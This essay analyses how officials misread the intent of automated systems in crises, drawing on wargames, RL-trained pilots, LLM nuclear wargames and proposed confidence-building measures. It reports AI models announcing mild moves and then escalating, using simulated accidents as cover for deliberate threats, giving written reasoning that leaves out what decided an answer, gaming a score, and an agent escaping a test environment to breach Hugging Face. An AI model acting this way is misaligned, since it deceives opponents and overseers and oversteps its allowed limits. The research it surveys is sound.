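Nobody was playing Purple. CSIS had fixed all of its moves before the game began, so nothing the players did could make it stop. The game shows how easily experienced people can discuss what a rival is trying to tell them when its behaviour comes from a fixed plan that can't respond to them. The same could happen when a rival delegates an action to an automated system. The game doesn't show that the players were naive, since players in a wargame are supposed to treat a fictional state as real, and the script was written to resemble a determined government.

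### Hesitation in front of an AI

Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) ran a much larger experiment. According to the VCU Wilder School, nearly 700 homeland security and emergency management workers from Britain, Germany, Slovenia and the United States played through a simulation of interference by a foreign government. The interference came from people alone, people with some help from AI, or an operation directed by AI.

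Whyte (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, reports that professionals grew wary of overstepping and reluctant to be assertive when they saw AI shaping the main events of the crisis. This did not happen when there was no AI or when it gave only limited help to human analysts. The amount of training people had also influenced how they reacted. (The paper's abstract describes the participants as coming from across the United States, which does not match the university's list of four countries, so it is unclear how far the results cover Europeans.)

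The added caution disappeared among people who thought AI could fully replace them in their jobs, and education did much less to make their choices prudent. Whyte calls this the "Great Machine" problem, meaning that people treat AI as a single, all-powerful thing instead of asking what a particular system can do. A captain who believes that an uncrewed boat's software never makes mistakes would have a similar problem, because they would be unlikely to think of a stuck rudder or a model error.

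Whyte's more recent study, *Bolts from the blue*, suggests that the hesitation may have little to do with the rival. As the Wilder School describes it, military and policy professionals took part in two large simulations with no AI, with AI as an aid, or with AI that had authority to decide. When AI was in charge, they hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence. The AI seems to have been one of the participants' own tools. If people react much the same way to their own side's AI as to an enemy's, they may be responding to an unfamiliar technology rather than to their beliefs about the enemy's intentions.

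Whyte's professionals were cautious, whereas Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experts wanted more retaliation when AI was involved. The results may differ because the two groups were at different points in a crisis. Whyte's participants were in the middle of events and did not know what the AI would do next, so it made sense to wait and ask for information. The experts were looking back at an accident that had already killed people. The same official might well hesitate during an AI-directed attack and call for punishment a week later, once investigators had explained what the AI did. No study has followed the same people through both stages.

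### What the experiments asked

The results look less contradictory once it is clear whose machine was involved and how much participants already knew about the act.

| Study | Whose machine | What participants knew about the rival's act | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin-Greenberg's games | Their own, or none | The rival had shot down an aircraft | Recommended response and the team's discussion |
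| CNAS | Their own or the rival's | The rival had sent or shot down an aircraft | Approval of military action |
| Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, on accidents | The rival's | It was an accident | Support for retaliation |
| CSIS | The rival's | The rival had attacked, with AI playing a known or unknown part | Responses and estimates of nuclear risk |
| Whyte (2025) | The rival's | A foreign government was interfering | Caution and assertiveness |

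Participants in these studies were never asked to decide whether an act was ordered, delegated or the result of a fault, and in most of the studies the scenario included part of the answer. The automation-bias experiments with members of the public and West Point cadets don't address this question either, because they tested trust in an adviser on the participants' own side.

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) goes further than most studies in asking what people believe about a rival. In its survey experiment on the British public, President Putin makes a nuclear threat in a crisis over Estonia. In one version humans keep control of the weapons, and in another he hands control to a machine. Among other things, the study tests whether automation makes respondents think a nuclear accident is more likely, which is a judgement about the rival's system and not just a choice of response. But Putin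 announces both the threat and the automation himself, so respondents don't have to infer his intentions from a machine's behaviour.

The experiments also differ from real crises. In the wargames, experienced people argued out their decisions together, as real staffs do, but there were only a handful of teams. The surveys reached hundreds of people, but they answered alone and risked nothing. In most of the experiments the participants were Americans, so the results provide little evidence about how Russian or Chinese officers would interpret an American machine. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that wargame players may also take more risks than they would in a real crisis. That would tend to inflate the number of teams that bombed Katunia, but it wouldn't necessarily change the difference between how teams responded to losing a crew and to losing a drone.

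A direct test of perceived intent would be fairly easy to design. Participants would read that a rival's aircraft had crossed the border at night and left without hurting anyone. Some would be told that it had a pilot on board, some that an officer was steering it from the ground, and some that software was choosing its route. They would estimate how likely it was that somebody had ordered the crossing, that the aircraft was following a general rule, and that it was lost, and then choose a response. Because nobody is hurt in any version, grief or anger over casualties could not explain differences in the estimates.

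The researchers would also need a group that chose a response without making the estimates first. Asking people about faults and general rules could suggest those explanations to them, whereas a duty officer watching a radar screen at night may have nobody to prompt them to consider either one.

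## Reading opponents that learn their own tactics

Some newer software learns its tactics instead of following rules that somebody wrote down. Engineers give it a way of scoring results and let it find which tactics score well, so its behaviour can surprise its owners as much as their enemies. An officer who remembers that a machine may be following a general rule will probably still picture a written one.

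### How a score becomes a tactic

Suppose engineers are training the software for an uncrewed patrol boat in a simulator. They award 10 points whenever an intruding ship turns away and deduct 20 whenever the boat hits it. At first the software chooses manoeuvres almost at random. After each encounter, a training program adjusts the numbers inside the software so that manoeuvres that led to a high score become slightly more likely in similar situations. Engineers call this method reinforcement learning. After millions of encounters, the software has a policy, a mapping from what the boat detects to what it does next. The engineers didn't choose the tactics, and they can't read the policy as a list of instructions.

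Suppose the system earns 10 points when the intruder turns away and loses 20 in a collision. Holding off at 500 metres makes the intruder turn away 30% of the time and never causes a collision, so it earns 3 points on average. Charging at the intruder and swerving at the last moment makes it turn away 80% of the time but causes a collision 10% of the time, so it earns 8 − 2 = 6 points. Training will favour the charge. A human helmsman who valued their own life at 1,000 points would expect to lose 92 points by charging, and would hold off.

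A captain who sees the boat charge may call it bold. If a helmsman were steering, the charge would show how much danger that person accepts. Because the boat learned the tactic, the charge shows only that the collision penalty in training was below 50 points, the point where the two tactics score equally. The engineers may have set the penalty at 20 without much thought. The owner can still lose a boat, however, so a navy that keeps the policy after several collisions has shown that it accepts that loss.

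"Cruel" and "cunning" can mislead in the same way. If slow ships turn away more often, the policy may single them out, and their crews will see this as cruel. A person who picks on the weak has overcome a reluctance to hurt people, which the boat never had. The policy may also turn the boat away and then bring it back, because simulated crews relaxed when it left. In a person, that feint would show an understanding of what the captain believes, but the policy may have learned only that the sequence scores well.

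### Head-on attacks in the AlphaDogfight trials

In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which eight teams entered AI pilots for simulated F-16 dogfights using only guns. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, had trained by reinforcement learning over billions of simulated rounds. It then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, callsign Banger, by five fights to none in a simulator.

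The AI pilot won largely by firing head-on as the two jets rushed towards each other. American training rules forbid human pilots to practise this attack because the jets could easily collide. A person who flew that way in combat would show a readiness to die, but the AI pilot's flying showed only that its training had not penalised collisions enough to make it avoid them.

Banger, the human pilot, wasn't risking anything in the simulator either, but he kept the habits he had formed over years of flying real aircraft under the training rules. The contest therefore matched two sets of learned habits, and only the pilot's had been formed where a crash could kill. The AI also received exact information about its opponent's position, which it would not have in a real aircraft, so the score is weak evidence of who would win in the air.

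AI pilots did not always fly this aggressively. In 2023, DARPA's programme had AI pilots fly a real, modified F-16, with safety pilots aboard, in practice fights against a crewed F-16. DARPA reported that the AI pilots followed the training rules. An enemy who had studied only the 2020 contest would have expected much more aggressive flying.

### A strange move in a chess game

Observers can also mistake a machine's error for deep calculation. Garry Kasparov was winning the first game of his 1997 match against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue when, on its 44th move, it moved a rook for no obvious reason. IBM's team resigned the game a move later. Frederic Friedel, who was helping Kasparov, later said that they checked the alternatives that evening and that Kasparov concluded Deep Blue had avoided the natural move because it had foreseen a forced loss more than twenty moves ahead.

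Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, gave another explanation in Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Campbell said a bug had kept the program from settling on a move, so it picked one at random.

Both halves of this story come from witnesses who were in a position to know, although Campbell's account became public only fifteen years after the match. The popular version adds that fear of the machine's foresight led Kasparov to resign the second game in a position that analysts soon found to be a draw. The evidence for this part is much weaker. Kasparov has denied that the rook move affected him in this way, and the high quality of Deep Blue's play in the second game is enough to explain his alarm. That game also led him to suspect human help. If Friedel is right, Kasparov attributed the rook move, which a bug had caused, to superhuman foresight, and a day later suspected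 that a human was secretly helping the machine.

Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second and scored them largely by criteria that its designers had tuned by hand, whereas the AI pilot learned its tactics. Strange moves are harder to judge when they come from a learned policy. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo, which had learned partly by playing against itself, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators first took for an error but that turned out to be excellent. Two games later it made several moves that looked just as odd and were bad. The experts could not distinguish the good move from the bad ones by strangeness alone, even though they could see the whole board.

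### How people treat a machine opponent

People also behave differently when they know they are playing a machine. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in which participants played games for money with a human or an AI. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Roughly half the participants cooperated with a human, and just over a third cooperated with an AI.

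Participants expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a person but took advantage of it anyway, so distrust doesn't explain the gap. A later study by Karpus and colleagues found this pattern in the United States but not in Japan, where people treated AI and human partners about equally, so it may not be universal.

If sailors behave like the American participants, a captain might cut across the path of an uncrewed boat that always gives way, but never do this to a crewed one. The boat's owners would see a warship repeatedly forcing their vessel aside and might well infer hostility towards their country, when the captain may have thought only that nobody aboard would mind. The experiments involved small sums and no danger of collision, so a real captain would probably be more careful.

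### Experts and language models in a Taiwan crisis

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn differently. Developers first train them to predict the next word in large amounts of human writing, then reward the kinds of answer they want. The trained models can write about honour, fear and resolve as people do. A government that suspects a rival's staff of using such a model may hope to predict the model's advice by asking what a human adviser would recommend.

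Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, tested how close the match is. They put 214 national security experts into 48 teams to advise an American president in a simulated crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels faced a US carrier group. In the second of two moves, a new American AI weapon misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese crews, and the teams had to respond to a China that either escalated or tried to preserve the status quo. Separately, three OpenAI models each simulated whole teams playing the same game.

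The humans and the models all adjusted their choices to China's posture, but they agreed less on individual choices. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, however, real differences are easier to miss. It is also odd that GPT-3.5, the oldest and weakest model, was the most humanlike.

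For an observer, the most useful result is that a mild opening is a poor sign of a mild adviser. Expert teams that began with calming actions went on to take aggressive ones in 65% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 86%.

Intelligence analysts also try to predict what governments will do from the temperament of the people in them, but that approach failed here. Lamparth and colleagues told the models that every player on a team was a strict pacifist, or that every player was an aggressive sociopath, and found no statistically significant difference in the actions the teams chose. The simulated players also hardly argued with each other, and the researchers describe their discussions as a "farcical harmony". All three models are now old, and newer ones may follow a character description better. But an analyst who knows a general well may still mispredict the general's decisions without knowing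 which model the general consults.

### Nuclear crises between models

Newer models do appear to take on a character. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games, against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number, up to 1,000, that the models couldn't see.

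At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level acts, which included alerts and threats as well as strikes.

The games also included occasional accidents, in which the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and notified only that model. The opponent saw the act and had to guess whether it was intentional. About 86% of the games had at least one accident, and some models tried to exploit them. In one game, Claude reasoned that its opponent might mistake an accident for "part of a calculated escalation strategy", which would provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

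Three times a model's move came out as all-out nuclear war, but only one of those moves was a choice.

| Model | What it chose | What its opponent saw |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | All-out nuclear war (1,000) | All-out nuclear war |
| GPT-5.2 | A final nuclear warning (950) | All-out nuclear war |
| GPT-5.2 | An expanded nuclear campaign (725) | All-out nuclear war |

Some readers of the study have made the mistake it set out to examine. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports that GPT escalated to all-out war in 14% of cases, without mentioning the accidents. Payne himself describes GPT-5.2 in some footnotes as having chosen all-out war, although he explains in the main text that it didn't. One of the two actions it did choose was still a large nuclear campaign. The people who made this mistake had a complete record of every choice, which no government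 would have in a real crisis.

Payne sums up Claude's personality as "a calculating hawk", GPT-5.2's as "Jekyll and Hyde" and Gemini's as "the madman". Some of this character came from the models' briefing, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Payne illustrates Gemini with a remark about an "unpredictable reputation", but according to its footnote, the remark comes from a game that Claude played against itself. An observer who attributed that remark to the model's temperament would have mistaken Payne's description of the leader for a trait of the model.

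### What a model's stated reasons are worth

These models explain themselves at length, but in Payne's games their announcements did not reliably predict their actions. The two matched about 70% of the time overall, and only half the time for Gemini. Claude's record depended on the stakes. It did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level actions, but it went further than it had announced in 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones.

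An opponent hears the announcement first, so it needs to work out how likely each act is given that announcement. Suppose that Claude acts at a low level on 70 of 100 turns and at a higher level on the other 30 (both figures are invented). About 59 of the low-level acts would follow a matching announcement, and about 20 of the higher-level acts would follow a milder one. If all of these announcements sound equally mild, an opponent that hears one will see a mild act about three times out of four. Most people would trust announcements with that record, even though the exceptions are the turns on which the crisis gets worse.

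GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude often went further than it had announced, but misread this as "poor self-calibration", as though Claude could not control its own escalation. Payne calls this projection, because GPT-5.2 valued consistency and did not consider that an opponent might exceed its announcements deliberately. If Payne is right that Claude was following a plan, GPT-5.2 made the opposite of the error Jervis described, in which governments see a plan behind a rival's muddle.

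A rival would not normally see a model's private reasoning, but the model's owners might, and they could share it as evidence that an act was unintended. The reasoning is not always good evidence of intent. On one turn Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks" of escalation, and then threatened strategic nuclear war. GPT-5.2's reasoning was more informative when it chose the nuclear campaign. It described strikes "strictly limited to military targets", which matched the campaign it chose rather than the all-out war that the accident produced.

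A model's written reasoning is evidence about what it will do, but it can leave out what decided the action. Payne writes that quoting such reasoning is "not anthropomorphism, but direct observation", but a quote only lets us observe what the model wrote, not how that reasoning affected what it did. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint to reach its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

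### Did the game cause the escalation?

Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tried a similar game and at first got almost no escalation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear states, Red and Blue, both played by AI. In the first, the states made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, the analysts gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the states again avoided war. In the third, the analysts told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

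League and Dawson suggest that the goal written into a game may cause the escalation, while Payne looks for the cause in the models themselves. The nuclear analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom League and Dawson are answering, blame training data full of writing about coercion and deterrence. Repeating a game many times can't settle this, because every copy of a model has the same bias. League and Dawson compare such repetition to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

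They admit that their own evidence is thin. They ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their moves freely while Payne's chose from a menu, so the menu might matter as much as the goal. But Payne's games give them some support. The scenarios told certain players that an opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that line when explaining why it had to press its advantage. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but rarely in games without one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the only cause.

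The dispute affects what a government should try to find out about a rival's model. It needs to know which model the rival has bought if the disposition lies in the model, or what the rival's officials typed into it if the disposition comes from the task. The officials chose those instructions, so in the second case the model's advice may reveal a good deal about what they want.

### Who sent the attack?

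A cyberattack can leave even the attacker's identity unknown. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a RAND exercise four times with participants playing senior American officials. In the scenario, an unknown attacker had seized control of vehicles, robots, and water and power systems through a cyberattack, and 26 people had died in Los Angeles.

The participants' plans depended almost entirely on whom they suspected of the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the participants wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system had escaped human control, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. These plans conflicted, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking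 for its help. Participants found some steps that made sense in every case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Fear of further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive options.

A week later in the scenario, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had no known motive. Smith and colleagues had designed the scenario to explore that danger, so it can't show how likely such an attack is. They also don't count how many participants suspected each culprit. Most participants in three of the four runs were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, though former senior officials also took part.

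In a smaller, real case, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had broken into its internal systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff did not yet know which model was responsible, but supposed that it was either a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had defeated or a freely available one without any. They also used AI to separate real damage from "decoy activity", a phrase that implies an attempt to mislead them.

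Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had breached Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Nobody had told the models to enter Hugging Face, but they had got out of a closed testing environment and gone looking for the answers to the test.

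Hugging Face was right that an AI agent had carried out the whole intrusion, but wrong to think a hostile user was behind it. It may also have been wrong to see decoys in the agent's activity. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports the company's later finding that most of the agent's 17,600 actions failed. A human intruder who made thousands of failed attempts might be laying a false trail, but software can make that many with little effort, so the failures need not have been deliberate.

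Adrien Carreira, who helped write the later report, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It had asked the system to simulate each destructive command rather than run it. This looks like caution, perhaps from training that discouraged damage, but simulating a command can also show an intruder what it has permission to do, which is useful whether or not the intruder cares about damage.

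This was a delegated act in that people set the goal and loosened the limits but did not order the intrusion. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to talk of a rogue AI as unnecessary anthropomorphism that shifted some of the blame away from a company whose staff had switched off the safeguards. That is a fair point about responsibility, but Cools's statement that "it followed specific instructions" makes the choice of target sound more deliberate than it was.

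Attribution was easier here than it would be between rival states. Even though OpenAI came forward and helped with the investigation, the public didn't learn who was responsible until eight days after the attack ended. A defence ministry whose test agent had broken into a foreign ministry might say nothing, leaving the foreign ministry, much like RAND's players, to suspect China or someone else.

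### Goals without fears

Observers can still attribute goals to machines. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, explained the Hugging Face intrusion to NPR by imagining a student who breaks into the teacher's house to steal the answers. This openly human comparison is a good one because Hugging Face stores data for AI tests, so an agent with the goal of passing a test had a reason to go there. Someone who knew the goal could have put the company on a short list of targets beforehand. The comparison becomes misleading if it leads anyone to expect the agent to feel guilty or give up after a few hundred failed attempts, as a student might.

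The intentional stance requires an observer to attribute beliefs and goals to a machine, but not human fears and limits. A pilot facing the AI from the 2020 trials could reason that it wanted a shot from the front and put little value on avoiding a collision. That reasoning would predict its next pass quite well, while assuming that it would pull away, as any human would, could be fatal.

Payne's games offer a comparison of the two approaches. In one game, Gemini judged GPT-5.2 by its character, expecting it to stay below the nuclear threshold because it had a long record of threatening more than it did. But GPT-5.2 was about to lose at a fixed deadline, and an opponent reasoning from GPT-5.2's goal would have had good reason to expect something drastic on the last turn, though this is easy to see in hindsight. The goal alone also wouldn't have explained why GPT-5.2 twice stopped short of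 choosing all-out war, which Payne thinks may be a result of its training.

An observer has to identify the goal that a system actually learned, which may differ from the one its owners intended. In 2016 OpenAI described an AI player that it had trained on a boat-racing video game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the player found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hitting the same three targets. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players. An observer who assumed that it was trying to win the race would have predicted almost nothing the boat did, though nearly all of it followed from trying to score points. A rival navy is unlikely to publish how it scores its automated boats, so a captain has to infer their goal from their behavior, ideally in more than one kind of encounter.

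A language model's move may sometimes have no goal behind it. League and Dawson also ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which the AI player for France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. They think it was reciting history instead of reasoning about the situation. An opponent could have predicted the invasion every time from the historical record. Asking what France stood to gain could have led to the wrong prediction in any game that had diverged from real events.

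## Ways to reduce misreading

Many of these mistakes begin when an observer never considers that a rule, a learned policy or a fault could have caused the machine's behavior. Armed forces can train people to consider these causes. Governments can also tell each other more about their machines, though each must then decide how much of a rival's account to believe.

### Training people to look for another cause

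The best-known case of an officer looking for another explanation involved his own side's machine. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) recounts how the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Petrov later explained that starting a nuclear war with five missiles made no sense, and that he distrusted such a new system. He knew what a real attack should look like and how his machine might fail, whereas a captain facing a rival's automated boat usually knows much less about either.

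Training could supply some of that knowledge. Instructors could show a crew the track of an approaching boat and ask them to name an order, a rule and a fault that would each produce it, and to predict what the boat would do next in each case. The actual cause should vary between exercises. If it is a broken rudder in nine drills out of ten, crews will learn to expect one, which could get them killed in a war zone.

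Carchidi (2025) argues in *The Evolution of How We Interpret (and Misinterpret) AI* that military education on AI should include the study of human cognition. People's only example of fully autonomous behaviour is themselves, so they should understand how human minds work before using them as a model for a machine. This education would help a captain who thinks an uncrewed boat is angry more than one who knows a computer controls the boat but thinks an admiral sent it.

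Two experiments on related kinds of training had different results. In one, from 2015, Morewedge and colleagues had people play a training game or watch a video about common biases, including the tendency to explain what others do by their character instead of their circumstances. The game cut measured bias by nearly a third or more immediately, and by almost a quarter or more two months later.

In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested a method that is closer to the drill above and that intelligence agencies teach. Analysts list every explanation and compare each piece of evidence with all of them. Analysts who had just learned the method were better at judging which information was useful than colleagues who used whatever approach they liked, but their final probability estimates were slightly less accurate.

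The error fell much more, by 61%, when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly and then averaged them across analysts. A defence ministry with a day to think could copy this by asking several analysts separately how likely each explanation is (an order, a rule or a fault), but a ship's crew with four minutes would not have time. Neither experiment involved weapons or a rival's machine, so the results are a reason to test the training on crews before relying on it.

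### Displays with more than one explanation

After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. One of its prototype displays listed the evidence for and against a contact being a threat, and the assumptions behind the assessment. In simulator trials, experienced officers who used the prototype system kept better track of the important contacts and spent less time asking each other for basic data. On the Vincennes, a display like this might have shown the aircraft's increasing altitude next to the label "F-14".

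A version for uncrewed craft could list "ordered", "following a rule" and "faulty" side by side as possible explanations for what a craft did, with the evidence for each. Reports of jamming nearby would go under "faulty", and an identical approach to every passing ship would go under "following a rule".

The wording of such a display could itself bias the crew. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that students estimated, on average, that natural causes accounted for 58% of American deaths. When other students estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. In the same way, a screen that lists a stuck rudder, a jammed receiver and a bad map separately, but has a single line for "attack", may make a fault look more likely than it is.

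Percentages would be even riskier. To calculate a 70% chance of a fault, the software would need data on how often the rival's boats break down, which the rival keeps secret. A crew might trust the number anyway, as the Patriot crew trusted the label on its screen.

### Buying time

If a crew can't tell why a boat has turned, it can try to gain time to find out. A boat two nautical miles away and closing at 30 knots arrives in four minutes. If the ship turns directly away at 20 knots, the gap closes at only 10 knots and the crew has twelve minutes.

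Turning away also helps the captain test whether an approaching boat is malfunctioning. A boat with a stuck rudder won't follow the ship, and a boat correcting a false position will keep heading for the point its navigation system has calculated. If the boat does follow, the captain can rule out most faults and conclude that somebody either ordered it to approach or programmed it to, but still won't know which.

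This requires room to maneuver, which a narrow strait may not offer, and turning away gives a rival what it wants if it is trying to push foreign ships out of the strait. The approach also suits peacetime better than a crisis. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by the retired US Navy submarine officer Thomas Shugart, points out that in naval missile combat the side that attacks effectively first usually wins, so a captain who suspects that a war is starting has good reason not to spend twelve minutes investigating the rudder.

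### Calling the owner

A hotline lets the captain's government ask who, if anyone, gave the order. The answer could correct either of the main errors, since the owner might admit to a fault, explain a rule or confirm a threat. A call will rarely help within four minutes, and even an honest duty officer may not know what the boat's software is doing. It is more likely to help afterwards, when the government is deciding whether to retaliate.

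A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. China called it a weather airship that the wind had blown off course. The Pentagon said it asked for a call between the two defence ministers straight after the shootdown, and that Beijing declined.

In *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart (2024) thinks this is because the two governments see such links differently. American officials think a hotline is most useful when relations are worst, while Chinese officials seem to treat it as a reward for better behaviour. Chinese officials also want American forces near China to feel at risk, because that may persuade them to stay away. Lawfare reports that military talks reopened after Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

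A working hotline doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. India and Pakistan had a military hotline in 2022, but Pakistan complained that India hadn't promptly warned it about the stray missile.

### Warning that a craft has strayed

The owner of a system could tell the other side when something has gone wrong with it. Shugart proposes that the United States and China agree on a way to announce that an uncrewed craft has "gone rogue", meaning that nobody has effective control of it. There is a nuclear precedent from 1971, when the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The Belarusian warning to Poland in 2025 was an informal notice of this kind, though Belarus didn't own the drones.

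A warning is good evidence of a fault only if owners with something to hide seldom give one. In an invented example, half of 100 border crossings are deliberate probes and the rest are lost drones. If owners give warnings for 40% of the lost drones and 4% of the probes, there are 20 honest warnings and 2 false ones, so a flight that comes with a warning has only a 9% chance of being deliberate. But once neighbours start to excuse any flight that comes with a warning, owners of probes will give warnings too. If they do so 40% of the time, the chance returns to 50%, and a warning no longer helps to distinguish probes from lost drones.

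A flight without a warning would also become more suspicious. With the first set of figures, 62% of such flights are deliberate. The suspicion would be unfair to an owner who doesn't know that a drone is missing, which is common when the fault is a lost link.

A state could make its warning harder to fake by also permitting the other side to shoot the craft down and keep the wreckage. A state that had sent a cheap decoy might not mind losing it, but one that had sent a drone to photograph radars would be giving the other side its cameras.

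### An agreement on autonomous incidents

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after years of close passes and collisions. It required ships to keep clear of each other and banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns at a passing vessel. Naval officers from both sides met every year to review recent incidents. CNAS credits the agreement with reducing the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions, though Soviet warships still shouldered American ones in the 1980s.

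In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on the same model. States would agree on how their autonomous craft should behave near other forces. They might also tell each other when they send such craft into disputed areas, and consult when something goes wrong. One aim is to clarify how much a machine's behaviour reflects human intention.

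Such an agreement mostly addresses delegated acts. Suppose states agree that uncrewed boats may approach a warship to identify it but must stop at 500 metres. If a boat comes in to 600 metres, the warship's captain can recognise a routine inspection and doesn't need to assume that an admiral ordered the approach. Outsiders can check compliance by measuring how close the boat came, even though they can't read its software.

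The same clarity could make a fault look worse. If everyone knows that these boats stop at 500 metres, one that keeps coming looks like a deliberate breach, even if its rudder is stuck. CNAS warns that in a crisis a state may see a violation as justifying escalation. An agreement therefore needs both a distance rule and a way to report loss of control.

States also abandon rules that put them at too great a disadvantage. For centuries, prize law required warships to look after the crews of the merchant ships they captured or sank. Submarines could do this only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and in the First World War the rule gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare. A navy that wants to block a strait with uncrewed boats will likewise have little reason to follow a rule that keeps those boats at a distance.

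Even without an agreement, a state could announce how its own machines behave. CNAS suggests declaring that an autonomous ship will fire only if someone fires at it. If every state adopted that rule and every machine correctly detected attacks, no machine would fire first. But a system that mistook warning shots for an attack would break the rule while appearing to follow it.

Existing agreements have large gaps. Shugart notes that a 2014 US-China memorandum and the multinational Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea both appear to exclude uncrewed warships. Under the memorandum, commanders should not point lasers at the other side's personnel, but it gives no guidance on blinding a boat's sensors or jamming its control link. These kinds of interference are the most likely to cause a fault that someone then misreads.

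In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and then struck it, causing it to crash. Shugart says this would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew. Wording that covered uncrewed aircraft might not have prevented the crash, because rules like these do little to stop a pilot who wants an incident, though they help states that want to avoid one.

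Shugart and Jacquelyn Schneider tested several versions of such rules in a tabletop exercise. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the scenario, a crisis in the South China Sea in about 2030 in which the United States and China both had large uncrewed fleets. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused. Shugart's practical reason was that the United States would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway.

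That is a good argument for adopting the rules, but the exercise is weak evidence that they reduce misreading. The players judged proposals that one of the organisers had written, and the published accounts don't compare how players interpreted the same act with and without the rules. Shugart also concluded from the exercise that such measures may not work in a full-blown crisis, when each side might want to risk its uncrewed craft because losing them is less likely to provoke a war.

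### Marking a craft or declaring its mode

Another proposal is for craft to signal how autonomous they are. Horowitz and Scharre suggest using paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts. For merchant ships, the navigation researcher Thomas Porathe has proposed a purple masthead light at night and a letter A on the symbol that represents the ship on other vessels' screens.

A captain who saw the purple light would at least consider that software might be controlling the craft. But CNAS lists an uncrewed craft's operating mode among the things outsiders can't verify.

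| Outsiders can often check | Outsiders usually can't check |
|---|---|
| Its position, speed and distance | Whether a person or software is controlling it |
| Its lights, markings and radio broadcasts | What it will do if someone attacks it |
| Whether it carries visible weapons | Which state owns it, if several have bought the model |
| Whether it follows agreed rules day to day | How many others are in the area |

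An owner could switch on the purple light while an officer steers the boat by hand, and later blame the software. An honest owner has a reason to leave the light off, because another captain might be more willing to crowd a boat showing it than one that might have an officer watching.

Even a light that accurately shows when a boat is operating autonomously can't fully establish intent, because an officer can order an autonomous boat to ram a ship. CNAS adds that operators have sometimes misunderstood the modes of their own systems, causing accidents, and that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be worse than no signal.

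A signal that something has gone wrong would be more useful. The international collision rules already require a ship that can't manoeuvre as it should to show two red lights, one above the other, at night. An uncrewed boat could switch these on by itself when its rudder stops responding, but not when someone has given it a false position, because its software wouldn't detect anything wrong.

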